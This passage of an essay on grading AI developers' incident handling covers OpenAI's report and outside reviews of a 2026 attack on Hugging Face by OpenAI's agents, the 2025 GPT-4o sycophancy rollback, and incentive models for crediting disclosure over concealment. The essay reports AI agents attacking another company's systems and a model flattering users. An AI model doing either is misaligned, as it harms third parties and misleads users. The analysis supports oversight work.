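*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's report as 37 pages, nearly all text, with a table of technical events at the end. In the report, OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The report therefore explains well why the checks failed.

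OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also has gaps. Forlini notes that it omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference weeks earlier. The report ends with a plan whose headings describe continuing work, such as "hardening" security and "accelerating" alignment. A grader would need to find dates and end points under those headings before treating the plan's items as commitments.

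The biggest improvement on 2025 was that outsiders checked OpenAI's account. OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its understanding of what the models had done. It also gave access to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which published a 91-page analysis on the same day. Hugging Face, the victim, had released its own postmortem four weeks earlier, with code and evidence from its systems. Readers could therefore compare OpenAI's account with those of Hugging Face and the two research groups, whereas the nearest equivalent for the April 2025 update was a collection of users' screenshots.

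METR and Redwood's independence had limits. METR (2026) explains that three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Excluding the repairs was an important gap by METR's own standard. Only a month earlier, it had proposed that a thorough investigation should examine whether a developer's planned repairs would address the causes.

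The investigators also had a lot of evidence to review in a short visit. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the agents' reasoning. If all three investigators were present for all six days, that is about 70 transcripts per person per day, so they presumably relied heavily on software to search them.

OpenAI could also remove information from the published analysis. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can't judge what is missing. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader compared the exercise to a cover-up. Another agreed that the limits were surprising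 but pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and then twice invited the investigators back when the data was inadequate.

A grader can reasonably give partial credit for verification here. The investigators were unpaid, saw raw evidence, and said what lay outside their scope. But OpenAI chose them and set that scope, and they did not assess whether OpenAI's repairs would work. It is also hard to measure how much OpenAI's habits have changed since April 2025, because the circumstances were different. This time another company had been attacked and had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so a purely internal account would have satisfied very few people.

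### Good writing and good safety

A sceptic could say that grading postmortems rewards companies for employing good writers. A developer with a skilled communications team can publish a frank, readable postmortem after a careless launch, while a more careful developer with cautious lawyers publishes a short, dull one. Praise from outsiders doesn't answer this objection. Willison (2025) was "really glad" that Anthropic had published so much detail, and had been delighted by OpenAI's postmortem in May, but he was judging the companies' explanations of their failures, not their safety.

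The objection partly applies to tone. Phrases like "the wrong call" make a company sound trustworthy and are easy to write, so a grader should give no marks for contrition. Facts are harder to produce by writing skill alone. Anthropic could report that 16% of requests were misrouted in a particular hour only because it had the records to calculate the figure. A company with poor monitoring would have to omit the number or invent it, and inventing it would be risky if employees or outside reviewers could find out.

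Skilled writers can still mislead by choosing what to include. OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May impressed readers with what it admitted about the testers. Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the warning might have been more precise than the postmortem indicated. The best protection is to let someone outside the company look at the records. If that isn't possible, a grader can ask every developer the same written questions about an incident, which also helps a company that is safe but bad at publicity.

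A grader can also hold back some of the credit until the developer follows through. Google warns that engineers who are rewarded for writing postmortems, but not for finishing the tasks in them, will leave the tasks undone. A grader might give half the marks when a postmortem is published and the rest a year later, depending on how many of its commitments the developer can show it has met. Under this scheme, OpenAI would have received half the marks in May 2025 for an account that was unusually informative but gave no figures on harm. To earn the rest in May 2026, it would have had to produce evidence for each promise, including some so vague that almost any evidence would satisfy them.

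## Whether credit for fixes weakens prevention

Giving points for rollbacks and postmortems may change how developers handle their next fault. Too much credit could make prevention look like a waste of money. A company that catches a model that flatters users before launch has nothing to show the public, while one that releases the model and then withdraws it gets headlines and some praise. If graders give too little credit, companies could leave a faulty model in service or fix it in the next update without saying so. Quiet fixes are easy with chatbots because a developer can replace the model under the same name, and few users could prove that anything had changed.

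Much of the evidence on these two risks comes from outside AI, from studies of how voters, managers and investors treat people who fix problems.

### Voters and natural disasters

American voters have given presidents a strong incentive to clean up after disasters and almost none to prepare for them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In simplified form, they estimated

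$$V_{ct} = \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + \gamma_c + \eta_t + u_{ct}$$

where $V_{ct}$ is the vote share of the president's party in county $c$ at election $t$. $D$, $R$ and $P$ are disaster damage, relief spending and preparedness spending per person, on a logarithmic scale. The terms $\gamma_c$ and $\eta_t$ adjust for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, and $u_{ct}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

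Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. An extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief spending, according to a separate calculation from national totals. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Voters ignored preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over its whole life. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Emergency officials told the researchers that the emphasis on relief grew partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims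 afterwards.

When Healy and Malhotra divided disaster relief by who received it, they found that only direct payments to individuals won votes. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none, though it was presumably just as visible as a cheque. This suggests that people don't reward work simply because they can see it, but the researchers had no measure of media coverage, so visibility may still play some part. A rollback is more like clearing debris than like a cheque, because it protects all users without paying them.

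Graders, unlike voters, can also deliberately look for prevention, so the study is a better guide to public praise than to expert grades. Commentators praised OpenAI for its speed and candour in 2025, but they could not have praised a competitor for stopping a similar model in testing, because they would never have heard about it.

### Managers who promote rescuers

Managers have more opportunity than voters to see prevention, but they often fail to reward it too. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and oil. They used observation, interviews and company records, and built simulations based on their findings. Most of the companies rewarded people who saved troubled projects at the last minute more than those who prevented the trouble. The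 rescuers rose to senior posts, where they were likely to favour people like themselves.

Repenning and Sterman trace the problem to a choice between doing the work and improving how people do it. Output is the hours spent working multiplied by *capability*, the amount each hour produces. In a made-up example, a team has 40 hours a week, spends 10 of them maintaining its tools and tests, and produces 10 units in each of the other 30, for a total of 300 units a week. If it drops the maintenance, output rises to 400. But if capability then declines by 5% a week, output is below 300 after six weeks.

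Because the gain is immediate and the decline is gradual, managers tend to credit the gain to their own firmness and blame the decline on lazy staff. They then demand more output, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

An AI developer could fall into the same trap by moving staff from building evaluations to launching updates. Most updates are sound, so nothing would go wrong for a while. OpenAI's unfinished sycophancy test in April 2025 fits this pattern, but the company has not explained why it didn't finish the test.

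The case studies also support the worry about penalties. At every company, engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared how managers would react. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress review the "liars' club". Each hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first, and the company found the problems later, when they cost more to fix.

An organisation can praise dramatic rescues while making people afraid to admit small faults. A grader could make the same mistake by giving generous credit for a famous rollback and deducting points for a minor fault that a developer disclosed unprompted.

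Repenning and Sterman did not choose their companies at random, and their theory began with two projects at one carmaker, so the cases are better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. A manager also has far more power over an engineer than an outside grader has over a company. A grade would affect the people who build and test models mainly through how their managers responded to it.

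### Investors and recalls

Investors may punish a company for announcing a fault, whatever a grader does. Researchers usually measure this with an *event study*, which compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return they would otherwise have expected:

$$AR = R - E(R)$$

A stock's *abnormal return* is its actual return minus its expected return. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* examined 29 recalls by Chinese listed companies from 2002 to 2008. The abnormal returns were significantly negative, and the losses were larger than those earlier research found for American companies.

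Findings conflict on whether companies benefit financially from recalling products before they are forced to. Research on Chinese companies has linked passive recalls, in which a company waits for outside pressure, to larger losses than proactive ones. Other work has found that voluntary recalls lower a company's share price in the short term but raise its value in the long term. Managers may care more about the short term because their jobs are at stake. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) cite Connelly and Shi on managers who suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects.

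A fall in the share price is also hard to interpret. Investors who hear of a voluntary recall may be reacting to the faulty brakes, not to the company's candour. They may react less to a forced recall because they already knew about the brakes. Nobody can run this kind of study on the GPT-4o rollback, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in April 2025. Openness can still hurt a developer outside the grade, so a grader who wants to encourage it may have to offset that harm.

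### A legal rule that protects repairs

American courts have long had to decide whether a repair should count against the person who made it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. If a landlord mends a broken stair after a visitor falls, the visitor can't present the repair as proof that the landlord was careless.

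The committee that drafted the rule gives two reasons for it in its notes. The first is that a repair is not really an admission, because an accident can happen without anybody being at fault. The notes quote an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that the world must once have been foolish because it "gets wiser as it gets older". The committee concedes that this reason alone would not justify the rule, since a repair may still be some evidence of fault. It gives more weight to the second reason, a policy one, which is that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them.

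The rule still allows a plaintiff to use a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes it. In a plane crash case, an appeals court allowed evidence that Boeing had later redesigned an alternator shaft, because it showed that the change was possible.

The rule also covers only measures that a defendant takes after the injury. Under it, somebody who fell ill on 26 April 2025 after taking HH's advice could not use the rollback to prove that HH was defective. The rule would not stop somebody whom the restored model harmed in June from presenting the rollback as evidence, because the rollback came before the injury. (The largest group of suits over GPT-4o is in a California court, and California has its own version of the rule.)

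*Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* in the Texas Rules of Evidence gives later safety measures the same protection, but it allows a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be used as evidence of the defect. A manufacturer there can repair a product without creating evidence against itself, but takes a risk by telling customers why. A public postmortem may not count as such a notice, but a developer's lawyers could still reasonably worry about publishing one, because federal courts disagree about which measures federal Rule 407 covers. Grades could help by rewarding disclosures that the law does not clearly protect.

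A grader could borrow the rule's main idea by deducting points for a faulty update but never for withdrawing it. This would be simple in the April case, because users' screenshots, the missing sycophancy test and the overruled testers are enough evidence of the fault without the rollback.

Excluding repairs as evidence of fault, as Rule 407 does in lawsuits, works less well for OpenAI's o4-mini rollback in June 2025, because outsiders know about that fault mainly through OpenAI's account of the rollback. A grader who ignored the account would have to treat the fault as though it had never happened. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents to replace the evidence they lose under the rule, but graders can't. Graders are also trying to predict how a developer will behave, so information about past faults is more useful to them. The committee's notes on the rule offer no data showing that companies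 would make fewer repairs without it. A sensible grade would count the fault, however it came to light, and add no penalty for the rollback.

### Do companies respond to grades?

These incentives matter only if companies care about their grades, and environmental ratings suggest that some do. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poor ratings to have the most effect, especially on companies that could improve cheaply. To test this, they treated a major rating agency's decision to expand the scope of its ratings as a natural experiment and examined the environmental performance of more than 650 American companies. An early version of the paper, *Shamed and Able*, reports that the results supported both expectations. According to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015), poorly rated companies cut their toxic emissions more than companies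 with good ratings or none.

Good ratings can weaken the behavior they reward. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe how large American companies reacted in the early 1990s when a rating agency, KLD, began labelling them as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. KLD hoped that the other companies would give more, but they did not respond. The companies with the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

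Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared extra scrutiny and did not want shareholders to think they were giving away too much money. The new average was also close to KLD's threshold, so some companies may have learned how much giving was enough to meet it. AI developers have less reason to hide a good safety record than those companies had to hide their charity, because customers and regulators want safe products. But a developer could still do only as much safety work as the next letter grade requires.

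Chatterji and Toffel's result about cheap improvements is more useful to a grader. Writing a test for flattery or putting dates on the promises in a postmortem costs little compared with retraining a model. A low mark for lacking either one would probably achieve more than a low overall grade, because the company would know where to start.

The effect of AI safety grades is harder to isolate. OpenAI's overall grade in the AI Safety Index rose from C to C+ in the second half of 2025, but lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity were also pressing the company to improve in those months. OpenAI does care enough to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and cite the rollback in its favour, while Alibaba did not return the survey. The incident indicator makes up only about 2% of the overall grade, so developers currently have little to gain or lose from how the index treats incidents. Both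 risks would grow if the Institute graded correction separately and gave that grade substantial weight.

### How much credit a disclosed fix should earn

An example with invented numbers shows how a grader could control both risks. Suppose a developer loses 10 points for a fault but regains $b$ points if it reverses and discloses the fault. If it conceals the fault instead, outsiders discover it with probability 0.4, and the developer then loses 15 points in total.

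A developer that openly reverses a faulty update loses $10 - b$ points, where $b$ is the credit for the fix. A developer that conceals the fault loses $0.4 \times 15 = 6$ points on average. The credit must therefore be at least 4 points for the developer to lose no more by reversing openly than by concealing, and below 10 for the fault to lower its grade. If the credit were more than 10 points, a developer could raise its grade by shipping a fault and withdrawing it.

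The lower limit depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If outsiders discover a concealed fault with probability $p$, openness pays when

$$b \ge 10 - 15p$$

| Chance of exposure | Average cost of concealing | Credit needed for openness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 |
| 40% | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 9 | 1 |
| 80% | 12 | None |

When exposure is unlikely, the grader has to forgive most of the fault to make honesty worthwhile for the developer. If the probability of exposure is above two thirds, the developer does better by being open even if it gets no credit.

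This suggests that the April rollback should earn little credit of this kind, since users had already made the flattery public. A grader who wants more honesty should give most of the credit for disclosing what outsiders might never have discovered, such as the testers' unease and the o4-mini fault.

Credit for openness also weakens prevention less than it may seem to. With a 40% chance of exposure, a developer that planned to conceal its faults already expected to lose 6 points for each one. If the grader offers 4 points for disclosure, the developer also loses 6 points for an open reversal, so its incentive to prevent faults is unchanged. (The grader would have to offer slightly more than 4 to make disclosure the better choice.) Credit does weaken the incentive for a developer that would have been open anyway, which now loses 6 points per fault instead of 10. Too large a credit weakens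 it for every developer. At $b = 9$, a developer that prevents a fault avoids losing only one point.

A grader must give more credit for openness if a frank postmortem also harms the developer in other ways. If the resulting lawsuits or lost customers hurt as much as losing 3 points, the credit needed to encourage honesty rises from 4 to 7 points at a 40% chance of exposure. At a 10% chance, the credit needed is 11.5 points, which is more than the deduction for the fault, so any credit large enough to encourage honesty would also cancel the penalty.

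A larger penalty for concealment could help. With a 10% chance of exposure and no outside costs, raising the penalty from 15 points to 60 would bring the necessary credit back down to 4. But the penalty can't lower the grade of a company that already has an F, like xAI in Current Harms.

It would be better to make exposure more likely, for example by having outsiders test models regularly and by protecting employees who report concealed faults. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 60% cuts the necessary credit from 8.5 points to 1. It also raises the expected penalty for a fault at a secretive developer from 1.5 points to 9, which gives developers more reason both to prevent faults and to disclose them.

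Giving less credit when a developer ships the same kind of fault again could encourage concealment, though it seems fair because the developer should have learned from the first. If the credit falls from 4 points to 2, the developer loses 8 points for an open reversal and still loses 6 for concealment, so it has a reason to hide the fault that outsiders most need to hear about. A grader could instead keep the credit for disclosure at 4 and deduct the extra points for failing to keep earlier promises, provided the developer would lose those points whether or not it disclosed the new fault.

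### Crediting prevention that nobody sees

Limiting the credit for fixes stops correction from crowding out prevention, but it doesn't reward a developer that catches a fault in testing. To reward that, a grader needs evidence of problems that were avoided. Blocked launches, outside audits and reports of near misses could each provide some.

A blocked launch is the most direct evidence that a check works, but few become public. OpenAI did not confirm that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper had reported it. Developers could publish the number of launches they block, but a high number may mean that they train many faulty models. Suppose one developer has ten faulty candidates and blocks eight, while another has two and blocks both. The first would report more blocked launches even though it released two faulty models and the second released none.

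Someone would also have to decide what counts as a launch. OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April update and discarded most of them, and a lenient grader could count each discarded candidate as a blocked launch. A developer could avoid this by reporting every candidate that reached its final review, with the result and the reason. Outsiders would still have trouble telling whether the company cancelled a release for safety or because the model was too expensive to run.

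Outside auditors could check those reasons by reading the records of recent launches, interviewing testers and finding out whether a warning had ever delayed a release. But companies tend to choose their auditors and limit what the auditors examine, as OpenAI did when it set the scope of METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. An audit of records may also show that a company follows its procedure without showing that the procedure catches faults.

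Auditors could test a company's pre-launch checks directly by slipping deliberately flawed models into the launch process. If the checks caught 14 of 20 such models, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. Building the flawed models would take work, and staff might recognise them or learn to expect them.

OpenAI could run its current launch checks on HH, a suitable model it already has, and let an auditor confirm whether they would block it. The result would be very informative if the checks failed to block HH, but less so if they blocked it, because OpenAI has had plenty of time to design tests around a known fault. The auditor should therefore also try models that flatter in less obvious ways.

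Near-miss reports describe faults that somebody caught before they did harm, perhaps by luck. If a manager had listened to the testers in April 2025 and stopped HH the day before launch, a near-miss report would have covered it. A grader could learn from such a report which check caught the fault, which checks missed it and what the company changed.

Near-miss reports depend on people's willingness to write them. If a grader rewarded the number of reports, people would file many trivial ones, and if each report counted as a fault, they would soon stop filing any. The engineers in Repenning and Sterman's "liars' club" would have had many problems to report and strong reasons not to report them. Rule 407 also gives American companies little help here, because it protects only measures taken after an injury. If a company changed its tests after a near miss and a related fault later hurt somebody,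 the rule would not exclude the earlier change from evidence.

Companies might report near misses more openly if they could do so in confidence to an independent body, which would share the lessons with other developers without naming the company. Graders would then not know whom to credit. The body could partly solve this by telling graders which companies take part and whether they have made the changes they promised, while keeping the incidents confidential. A grader who hears nothing from a developer should mark its near-miss record as unknown, since silence could equally mean excellent checks or staff who are afraid to speak.
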